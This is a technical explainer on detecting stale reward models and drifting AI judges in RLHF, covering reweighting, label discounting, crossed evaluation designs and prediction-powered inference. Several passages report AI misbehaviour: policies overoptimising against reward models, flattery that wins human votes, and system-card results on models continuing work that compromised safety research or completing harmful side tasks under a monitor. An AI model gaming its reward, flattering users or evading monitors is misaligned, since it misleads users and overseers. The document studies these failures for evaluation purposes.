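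How to fix a stale reward model depends on why it went stale. If the policy now writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from, the old labels are still correct, and the developer needs labels for the new answers. If people's preferences have changed, some of the old labels are now wrong, and training on them does harm.

To tell which has happened, the developer can follow the procedure for renewing a held-out set and have today's raters label some old test pairs together with *on-policy pairs*, in which the current policy wrote both answers. Suppose the reward model agrees with the original labels on 75% of the old pairs, with the new labels on 72% of the old pairs, and with the new labels on 66% of the on-policy pairs. Then about 3 points of the 9-point drop come from changed labels and 6 from changed answers. Detecting the 6-point gap reliably takes about 930 pairs of each kind,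 and detecting the 3-point gap takes about 1,300 old pairs if the majority label flips on 15% of them.

### Answers the reward model never learned from

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used the word "stale" for this problem. Developers usually train the reward model on answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning, and training then moves the policy's answers further and further from those. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why collecting more labels for the old answers doesn't help. They describe the problem as *covariate shift* under a *misspecified model*. Covariate shift means the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels stays the same. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces that rule exactly.

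Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and dislike them beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If its training answers are all between 50 and 200 words long, the line slopes upwards. The policy then learns to write 600-word answers, which the reward model scores highest. A million more labels on short answers would only estimate the upward slope more precisely.

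In symbols, let L(θ, π) be the average error of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by policy π. Training finds the parameters θ° with the smallest error on the original policy π₁. The best parameters for the current policy πᵢ are some other set, θ*, so

L(θ°, πᵢ) ≥ L(θ*, πᵢ).

The two sides are equal if the policy hasn't changed, but otherwise there is usually a gap, even with unlimited labels from π₁.

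Ackermann and colleagues try to close the gap without new labels by giving more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair of answers A and B is

w = [πᵢ(A) × πᵢ(B)] / [π₁(A) × π₁(B)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. The probability that people prefer A to B would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of that weight, so it cancels. This assumes that people's preferences haven't changed, so the method can't correct for staleness caused by changing preferences.

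In the main experiment, small language models learned to summarise forum posts, and a much larger reward model stood in for people. The summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% with the correction. But the correction's weights may not account for most of the gain. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any correction to the reward model.

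Reweighting also can't add information that the old pairs lack. If none of them contains a 600-word answer, reweighting them won't show how people feel about one.

### Labels that people would no longer give

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with changing preferences. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's hidden score depends on the date. Training then discounts old labels, so that a label from time step t has the weight

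γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13 or 14 steps, and a label 50 steps older than the newest counts for 8% as much. Discounting also makes the result noisier. With equal numbers of labels in each of 100 steps, the estimate is about as noisy as one from 39 steps of equally weighted labels.

They tested the method on simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the earlier pairs and another labelled the later ones. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the discounted method predicted current preferences up to 20 points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When nothing had changed, the two methods did equally well. In another experiment, survey opinions moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method was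 right more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. In a third experiment, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. The method also compensates for a change without detecting one, so it can't replace relabelling.

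Human raters are inconsistent, which complicates relabelling. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder comparisons. Models trained on the least stable participants' choices made more errors, and their error rate rose over time.

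Some participants seemed to have simplified their rule, such as by considering fewer of a patient's features, while others seemed to choose more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection but not one that comes from tiredness, and that choices alone often don't show the cause. Repeating pairs within a session at least measures raters' ordinary inconsistency. If raters reverse 12% of their choices both within an hour and after a year, the later reversals aren't evidence of a new preference. If they reverse 25% after a year, something other than ordinary inconsistency has probably changed.

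*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes to avoid retraining by showing the model recent choices as examples so it can infer the current preference. The method also uses how long each person took to choose, since the choices alone don't determine that preference. Updates could then take fewer resources, but the developer would still need recent choices from people.

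### Testing the reward model on fresh pairs

The most direct check is to compare the reward model's accuracy on newly labelled on-policy pairs with its accuracy on the old test set. An experiment on judges shows that this comparison is less simple than it looks.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, divided nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The researchers trained some judges on the weak group's answers and others on the strong group's, then tested all of them on both. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. They define two measures:

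FutureProof = (weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers) − (its accuracy on weak answers)

RefreshAdvantage = (strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers) − (weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers)

A negative FutureProof means the judge does worse on newer models' answers. A positive RefreshAdvantage means training on newer answers helps. The table gives both in percentage points, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for maths questions that the judges hadn't trained on. The three values in a cell are for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and the two combined. In SFT, the judge imitates correct verdicts. The second column shows the accuracy gap between strong and weak answers for the same model without any judge training.

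| Base model | Untrained, strong minus weak | FutureProof (SFT, DPO, both) | RefreshAdvantage (SFT, DPO, both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −4.2, −5.5, −3.2 | +0.3, +7.0, +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | −4.7 | −4.0, −1.6, −3.5 | +2.0, +4.3, +7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | −2.7 | −0.9, −3.2, −6.2 | +1.1, +4.4, +5.9 |

Singh, Xu and colleagues take the negative FutureProof values as evidence that judges fail to generalise to newer models, but most of the drop may occur because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The untrained judges, which had learned from neither group's labelled answers, lost 3.5 points on average, almost as much as the 3.6 points the trained judges lost. This comparison is rough because the untrained judges were much less accurate to begin with. Still, a developer who sees a reward model score 75% on the old set and 71% on fresh pairs can't conclude that the model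 is stale.

RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem because both judges score the same pairs. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged 4.1 points. The judges trained on strong answers were 1.1 points worse on average on weak answers, so they weren't better judges in general. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the pattern was the same but weaker, with FutureProof between −0.1 and −1.8 and RefreshAdvantage between +1.3 and +4.4. All of these labels record whether an answer is correct, so the effect on preferences could differ in size.

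A developer can calculate RefreshAdvantage for a reward model by retraining it on some of the fresh labels and comparing the old and new versions on the rest. Detecting a 5-point advantage takes roughly 470 test pairs, as in the earlier comparison of two judges. A clear advantage is the best single reason to pay for a full round of new labels.

The test prompts should also be new to both versions. The Mistral judge trained with DPO on strong answers was right on 79.1% of new answers to its training questions but 69.7% of answers to new questions. That 9.4-point gap is larger than any RefreshAdvantage in the table, so reusing training prompts could completely hide a stale reward model.

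Retraining has to be thorough, too. Singh, Xu and colleagues gave the three weak-trained DPO judges one extra pass over strong answers, but on new questions all three were still about 4 points less accurate than judges trained from scratch. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the extra pass almost removed the advantage of training from scratch for two of the three.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* suggests having an off-the-shelf language model score the answers directly, which leaves no trained reward model to go stale. The untrained judges in the table are a reason for caution, because they were less accurate on strong answers too, and much less accurate than the trained judges on both kinds of answer. A large current model would probably do better.

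A serious limitation of on-policy pairs is that they can't reveal a fault that all of the policy's answers share. If the policy flatters the user in every answer, for example, both answers in each pair flatter, and the test can't show whether the reward model prefers flattery to plain speech. Detecting such a fault requires comparing the policy's answers with those of a different policy.

### Plotting reward against human votes

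The developer saves the policy at regular points in training, has people compare each saved version's answers with those of the starting policy, and plots the average reward alongside the human win rate. If the reward keeps rising while the win rate levels off or falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is known as *overoptimisation*. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem whose true reward is known. As the policy changed, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's own samples, and the true reward rose and then fell.

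A developer can detect a stale reward model before the win rate falls by comparing the win rate it predicts with people's actual choices. The reward model predicts a win rate because, under the Bradley-Terry model, each difference in reward implies a probability of winning. Suppose it predicts that the current policy beats the starting policy 80% of the time, but people choose the current policy only 60% of the time. In Bradley-Terry scores, the predicted lead is 1.39 and the actual lead is about 0.41, so the reward model overstates the improvement more than threefold. About 50 votes are enough to detect a discrepancy this large, whereas detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% between two saved versions of the policy takes about 1,500 votes for each version.

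Some reward models exaggerate from the start, so the developer should first make the same comparison on pairs from the starting policy. Only an increase in the discrepancy suggests staleness.

Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the full distribution of a reward model's scores with that of a larger model that stood in for people. The distributions moved apart again late in training, and the average scores didn't show how far. The win rate is therefore worth checking separately for the answers with the highest rewards, since training pushes the policy towards them.

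The check depends on what voters reward. If a policy wins votes by flattering people, as the GPT-4o update did, the reward and the win rate will rise together. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Ackermann and colleagues used human votes, so it is unclear how well their simulated curves match what real voters would produce.

### Measuring distance from the original policy

Human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence costs almost nothing, because it uses only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same answers:

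KL = average of ln[πᵢ(answer) / π₁(answer)], over answers written by πᵢ.

The KL divergence of the current policy from the original is measured in nats. If the original policy used bullet points in half of its answers and the current one uses them in 90%, that difference alone contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. The contributions of all the words in an answer add up, so the total for a long answer can reach hundreds of nats.

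Many developers subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward during training, to keep the policy near the answers the reward model learned from. They can also use the distance as a warning sign. In the first round of training by Wolf and colleagues, the score from the stand-in for people collapsed to below zero once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. After the researchers retrained the reward model on newer answers, policies at the same distance still had positive scores, so no single distance is safe for every reward model.

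A sensible rule is to collect a small batch of fresh labels whenever the policy moves beyond the largest distance at which the developer has tested the reward model. The developer should measure this distance from the policy that wrote the reward model's training answers, because the distance from the most recent policy can stay small in every round while the total distance grows.

Like the Goal Drift Index, KL divergence doesn't show whether a change was good or bad. It also can't detect changes in people's preferences. If the developer leaves the policy unchanged for two years, the divergence stays at zero, however much people's standards have shifted.

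### Disagreement among reward models

Another check that needs no new labels is to train several reward models on the same pairs, from different random starting points, and compare their scores. The scores should mostly be similar for answers like those in the training data and differ more for unfamiliar ones. Since the zero and spread of each model's scale are arbitrary, the developer first standardises its scores using their mean and standard deviation on the original policy's answers. If the typical difference between models doubles on the current policy's answers, their scores for those answers are probably unreliable. The answers whose scores differ most are good candidates for human labelling.

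These reward models can share mistakes. If raters slightly favoured long answers, every model will have learned to favour them. A change in people's preferences won't make the models disagree either, because they all learned the old preferences. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound. A sharp rise in disagreement is still a good reason to collect labels.

A second reward model trained on different data can serve as a check because it is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. Meta used a second, more general reward model this way when it trained Llama 2 in 2023.

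The evidence for disagreement as a warning sign is indirect, because Wolf and colleagues used groups of reward models to supply the training reward, not to detect problems. Averaging the group's scores worked no better than using the newest model alone when the reward models were very small, but with models about twice as large, both the average and the lowest score in the group worked considerably better. According to the title of a 2024 paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

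### What repeated retraining achieves

When the checks show that a reward model is stale, the usual remedy is to collect labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic researchers were the first to repeat this cycle, in 2022. Anthropic's reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers because the training data contained too few such answers. For Llama 2, Meta also collected fresh labels in each round.

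Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of training to find out what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. In each round, the latest policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels. Most results come from eight repetitions.

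| What to carry over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, the average or lowest score of all, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smallest reward models |
| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a blend of old and new | Restarting from the original was most robust |

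Over the rounds, retraining brought the reward models' scores closer to the labeller's, even though the models were small. Gauthier and colleagues had warned that retraining can instead reinforce a reward model's mistakes. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The result on starting policies matters most for drift. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score from the labeller never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one. Restarting from the original policy does undo it, but also discards any useful training.

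The advice to keep all the preference data is less general. By the fourth round, keeping everything gave the reward model four times as many labels as the other options did, which probably explains much of its success. The simulated labeller also never changed its preferences, so old labels were always correct. Real people's preferences can change, and the experiments by Son and colleagues suggest against keeping all the data in that case. A developer should keep the old labels if today's raters still mostly agree with them, and discount or replace them if not.

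### Judges that change along with the policy

Some newer systems update the reward model automatically as the policy trains, which can work well when there is an outside measure of success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, describes RLER, a system that refits its reward model to the robot's own attempts between rounds. On two tasks with a real robot arm, two rounds raised the success rate from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%. That was 8 to 12 points better than with an unchanged reward model.

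An updated judge isn't always more accurate. *JET* (2026) compares a fixed judge with an evolved one on the same records of AI agents at work. The records came from two agent programs, one adapted under each judge, so neither judge had the advantage of scoring only agents that had adapted to it. The evolved judge's scores were 23% to 25% closer to the true reward on partly completed tasks, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures.

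It matters where the judge's new information comes from. In *DCRL* (2026), the reward model starts as a copy of the policy and changes alongside it. In a method called Co-Rewarding, which *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes, the reference answer comes from a slow-moving average of the policy:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current policy.

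This average model answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If α is 0.99, the average reflects roughly the last 100 steps. It smooths out sudden changes, but if the policy gradually comes to prefer a wrong answer, the average model will probably come to prefer it too.

The rule for triggering an update can also miss a stale reward model. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) revises the judge's rubric when rewards stay saturated and so give the policy little to learn from. A reward model that confidently gives responses very different scores for the wrong reasons wouldn't trigger a revision.

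Every update also changes what a score means, sometimes on purpose. The system in *AMARIS* (2026) can either patch a rubric to fix an error or upgrade it to set a higher standard. After an upgrade, an answer that used to score 8 might score 6, so a flat reward curve could hide improvement. The review of robot learning describes a partial solution called PEBBLE, a method that rescores all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Rescoring a language model's saved answers works the same way, but it applies the newest reward model's mistakes to the entire series.

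An external test can show whether the judge itself has deteriorated. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts its judge to the latest policy in each round and tests every version on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain, 3.7 points, on chat. The judge therefore didn't lose its general ability while adapting. But like any fixed test set, RM-Bench contains none of the latest policy's answers.

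## Combining the measurements to find what moved

A stale reward model, a more lenient judge and stricter raters can all make scores misleading, and most of the checks so far test for only one of them. A *crossed design* tests for several at once. The old judge, the new judge and people today each score answers from both the old and new generations. The developer then compares these scores with the ratings people gave the old answers at the time.

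### Seven numbers from one comparison

In an invented example, two generations answer the same prompts, and every judge or person approves or rejects each answer. The table gives the percentage of answers approved.

| | Old judge | New judge | People then | People today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 70 | 76 | 70 | 62 |
| New answers | 71 | 78 | none | 60 |

The headline gain of 8 points is the difference between the old judge's score of 70 for the old answers and the new judge's score of 78 for the new ones. The other numbers show where the gain came from.

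| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New judge minus old judge, on old answers | +6 | The new judge's extra leniency |
| New judge minus old judge, on new answers | +7 | The same, on new answers |
| New answers minus old, by the old judge | +1 | Change in quality plus change in the old judge's offset |
| New answers minus old, by the new judge | +2 | Change in quality plus change in the new judge's offset |
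| People today minus people then, on old answers | −8 | Change in the human standard |
| New answers minus old, by people today | −2 | Change in quality by today's standard |

Of the headline's 8-point gain, 6 points come from the new judge's greater leniency and 2 from the improvement in its scores between the old and new answers. People's ratings fell by 2 points over the same change. The new judge scored the old answers 14 points higher than people did (76 against 62) and the new answers 18 points higher (78 against 60), so its overrating grew by 4 points.

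The old judge's overrating also grew, from 8 points to 11, so 3 of the 4 points appear with either judge and only 1 is specific to the new judge. Going back to the old judge would not solve the problem, because both judges seem to give higher scores for something in the new answers that people don't favour.

One cell is empty because the new answers didn't exist when people first rated the old ones. If people's approval has since dropped by 8 points for every kind of answer, they would have approved 68% of the new answers back then. But if, for example, people have mainly turned against flattery and the new generation flatters more, the figure would have been higher than 68%. The old judge's 71 can't settle this, because the judge matched people's approval rate on the old answers but may have rated the new ones differently from how people would have at the time.

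### Which differences are large enough to trust

Suppose each group of human ratings (each *arm*) contains 500 independent ratings. The standard error of the 2-point decline is then

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The 95% range runs from a decline of 8 points to a gain of 4, so the ratings don't establish that the new generation is worse. They do make a gain as large as the headline's 8 points very unlikely. An 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point decline would require

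n = 7.85 × 0.4756 / 0.02² ≈ 9,300 ratings per arm,

where 0.4756 is the sum of the two variances, 0.62 × 0.38 and 0.60 × 0.40. At one to ten dollars a rating, the two arms would cost between about $19,000 and $190,000.

The 8-point shift in the human standard has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 4-point growth in overrating could be chance, because it depends on the same human ratings as the 2-point decline. The judges' own figures can be much more precise. If each judge scores 5,000 answers per generation, the 6 points of leniency are almost certainly not chance, although the old judge's 1-point gain still could be.

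The developer can therefore be confident that the new judge is more lenient and that people have become harder to please, but still doesn't know whether the model got worse.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human ratings

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a judge's scores to make a human estimate more precise without adding the judge's bias to it. The simplest version takes the judge's average on answers that nobody has rated, and corrects it by the average gap between people and the judge on answers that both have scored:

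estimate = M_unrated + (H − M_rated).

H is the human average, and M_rated and M_unrated are the judge's averages on the rated and unrated answers. Suppose the new judge approves 78% of 5,000 unrated new answers. Of the 500 that people rated, the judge approves 80% and people approved 60%. The estimate is 78 + (60 − 80) = 58%. Going by the judge's scores, the rated sample was slightly better than average, so the method lowers the human figure from 60% to 58%.

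A weak judge is poor evidence about the sample, so a refined version gives its scores a weight λ:

estimate = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated).

With λ = 1 this is the simple version, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If the rated answers are a random sample of the generation's answers, the two judge averages are equal in expectation, so the judge's leniency cancels whatever the weight. The weight that gives the smallest error is

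λ = cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × var(judge)],

for n rated and N unrated answers. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with people's, λ is about 0.54 here and the estimate is 58.9%. The standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.9.

A developer who used the judge's scores alone would report 78%, with a margin of error of about one point, although people approve only about 60%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found the same problem in every one of its tests on real data, where a confidence interval that treated the machine's predictions as correct missed the true value.

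*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings based on votes. To correct for arenas that show some pairs of models more often than others, it gives more weight to votes on pairs that were less likely to appear. It gives a judge's predictions nearly zero weight where they do little to reduce the error.

### How many human ratings a judge can replace

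Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, n human ratings combined with unlimited judge scores are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human ratings alone. They prove that no unbiased method does better when answers are sampled at random and all verdicts are yes or no. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers are. This gives the limit that Kohli cited, that such a judge at most doubles the value of each human rating.

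This limit applies even when the agreement rate is high. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 900 of the answers. If the judge rejects 50 good answers and accepts 50 bad ones, half of the answers it rejects are good. The correlation is only 0.44, so adding the judge's scores to 1,000 human ratings gives about the same precision as 1,250 human ratings alone. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its scores would add no information.

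Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could in principle multiply the value of the ratings by up to four.

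In the invented example, people approve only 60% of the new answers, so a judge could be right more often than the model and the theorem may not apply. But the judge's overrating sets a similar limit. If a judge approves 78% of answers and people approve 60%, they must disagree on at least 18%, so the correlation between their verdicts can't exceed 0.65. Even with the highest possible correlation for both generations, detecting the 2-point decline takes about 5,000 ratings per arm. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 7,000.

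An old judge can show a decline because newer models have become better than it is. Suppose a judge marks true-or-false questions by comparing a model's answers with its own, and the models being tested get right everything that the judge gets right. Dorner and colleagues prove that better models then get lower scores, because every additional question a model gets right is one that the judge marks wrong. They also used Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, to supply the answer key for ten leading models, and the ranking changed considerably.

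### Why each generation needs its own ratings

Developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for every later generation. The usual correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of good answers it approves) and *specificity* (the share of bad answers it rejects):

estimate = (judge's approval rate + specificity − 1) / J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

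J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If the error rates are the same for both generations, the judge's scores change by J times the real change in quality, so the correction is to divide the change in scores by J.

Suppose the new judge approves 90% of the old answers that people approve and 53% of those they reject. This gives the 76% in the table, and J is 0.37. Applying the same error rates to the new answers turns the judge's 2-point gain into 2 / 0.37 = 5.4 points. The corrected approval rate for the new answers is 67%, but people approve 60% of them, so the correction increases the error in the comparison.

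The judge's error rates did not stay constant here. If they had, its score would have fallen from 76 to about 75 as human approval fell from 62% to 60%. Its overrating would still have grown by about 1 point, because a judge with fixed error rates overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows. The other 3 points of growth would mean that the judge treats the new answers differently.

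Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with real models. When Mistral Large judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
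| Rogan-Gladen, one set of human labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only the prediction-powered estimate identified the better model, and even its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models. On maths questions, J was higher and its difference between models could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen although the two models were almost level.

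A developer can check a new judge on existing anchor items, as long as the human standard hasn't changed, but a new generation's answers need new ratings.

### Measuring the noise and splitting the total

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* examines whether fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts being stopped by its operator. It begins with a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the approval rates of the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

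The test also showed that the AI scorer contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would reduce the noise more than improving the scorer would. Rewordings of a question don't count as new questions. The study used six wordings of each of its 30 questions, and because answers to them were correlated, it calculated its errors from the 30 questions instead of the 180 wordings.

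When a comparison shows no change, the paper reports the largest change the data do not rule out. In the invented example, a developer can likewise report that human approval has not risen by more than about 4 points.

The paper also shows that an overall score can hide a large change in one dimension. In a preliminary run, the researcher fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dimensions. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18. A repeat with newly written questions found a drop of 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. A smaller drop was to be expected, because the researcher had chosen that dimension for its large first result.

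The 2-point decline in the invented example could hide something similar. Suppose advice questions are a fifth of the prompts, and people's approval of the answers to them fell from 62% to 40%, while approval of the other answers rose from 62% to 65%. Overall approval is still 60%. With 100 ratings per arm, the 22-point fall has a standard error of about 7 points, so the developer would probably detect it even though overall approval shows no clear change. But testing five categories raises the chance of a false alarm to about 23%, so the developer would need to confirm the result on new questions.

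Test settings can also hide a change. In the same study, a model fine-tuned on data in which 75% of the advice was harmful scored only 1 point below the comparison model on self-interest when it reasoned before answering, but 30 points lower with reasoning switched off. A developer should run both generations with reasoning on and with it off. The study also found differences of up to 3 points between servers running the same unmodified model, so both generations should run on the same server. These results come from two small open models and deliberate fine-tuning, and larger models may behave differently.

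### What developers publish

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use parts of the crossed design. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results for older models alongside those for the new one. In one test, Anthropic measured how often models continued work that compromised safety research. Opus 5 did so 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8, 1.7% for Mythos Preview and 13.6% for Mythos 5. Showing several older models is useful because the improvement looks much larger against Mythos 5 alone than against Opus 4.8.

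Another test measures whether models can complete a harmful side task unnoticed. Anthropic used an older model, Opus 4.6, as the monitor for every model, which makes the results easier to compare across generations. Opus 5 completed the side task more often than recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts, so its rate of undetected success stayed below 1%.

Some results in the card show why a total score should be split into its parts. On a test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 had a higher net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) than Opus 4.8. Its accuracy was 11% higher, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. A user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one might consider this a decline. On a test of how carefully models investigate before acting, Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, this was because Opus 4.7 was more hesitant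 to act, not because it was more thorough.

The tests also change. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic's main audit uses one model to probe the tested model in simulated scenarios and another to judge it on roughly 30 dimensions. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, Anthropic upgraded the audit for Mythos Preview by adding real computer tools in an isolated environment. Scores from before and after such an upgrade are comparable only if the older models take the new version too. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6 on safeguards but also mentions an update to its multi-turn tests, so comparing the two models on those tests requires running Sonnet 4.6 on the updated version.

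Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a score that changed because the scoring method changed, while the model stayed the same. After release, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a web-search test. The new method flagged nine more answers. Anthropic marked them wrong without running the model again, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the other single-agent scores still reflect the old method.

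In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called one test of AI-run influence campaigns inconclusive because it seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets.

In the invented example, evaluating both generations with the same audit would reduce the gain from the headline's 8 points to the 2 points measured by the new judge. Only the human ratings would show that the improvement might not be real.

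### From pattern to likely cause

Several of the patterns in this table can occur together. The likely causes assume that the differences are larger than the noise.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The new judge scores old answers higher than the old judge does | The new judge is more lenient | Measure the shift on anchor items, then equate the scores or re-score the whole series |
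| The same judge's scores for fixed answers shift between dates | The provider changed the judge, or its prompt or settings changed | Compare the recorded settings, and use the betting process to monitor the judge between scheduled checks |
| People today approve fewer of the old answers than people did then | The human standard or the group of raters changed | Compare returning and new raters on the control items |
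| Both judges and people report a similar change | The model changed | Repeat on fresh prompts and report each dimension separately |
| Judges report a gain and people a loss | The judges favour something in the new answers that people don't | Have people review the answers with the largest gaps, and compare which features judges and people reward |
| The total is level but one dimension moves | Changes in different areas cancel | Test that dimension again with new questions |
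| The difference is no larger than between two runs of an unchanged model | Noise | Report the largest change the data could hide, and add questions |
| Each generation beats the last, but the newest doesn't beat the first by as much as predicted | The raters or prompts changed, or preferences don't add up | Repeat the earlier steps alongside the bridge comparison |
| Reward rises in training while the human win rate stays level or falls | The policy is exploiting a flawed or stale reward model | Label fresh on-policy pairs and test whether a retrained reward model does better |
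| People approve an answer at first but not after checking it | The new generation is better at pleasing people than at helping them | Report the two kinds of rating separately, and add pairs in which the less agreeable answer is right |
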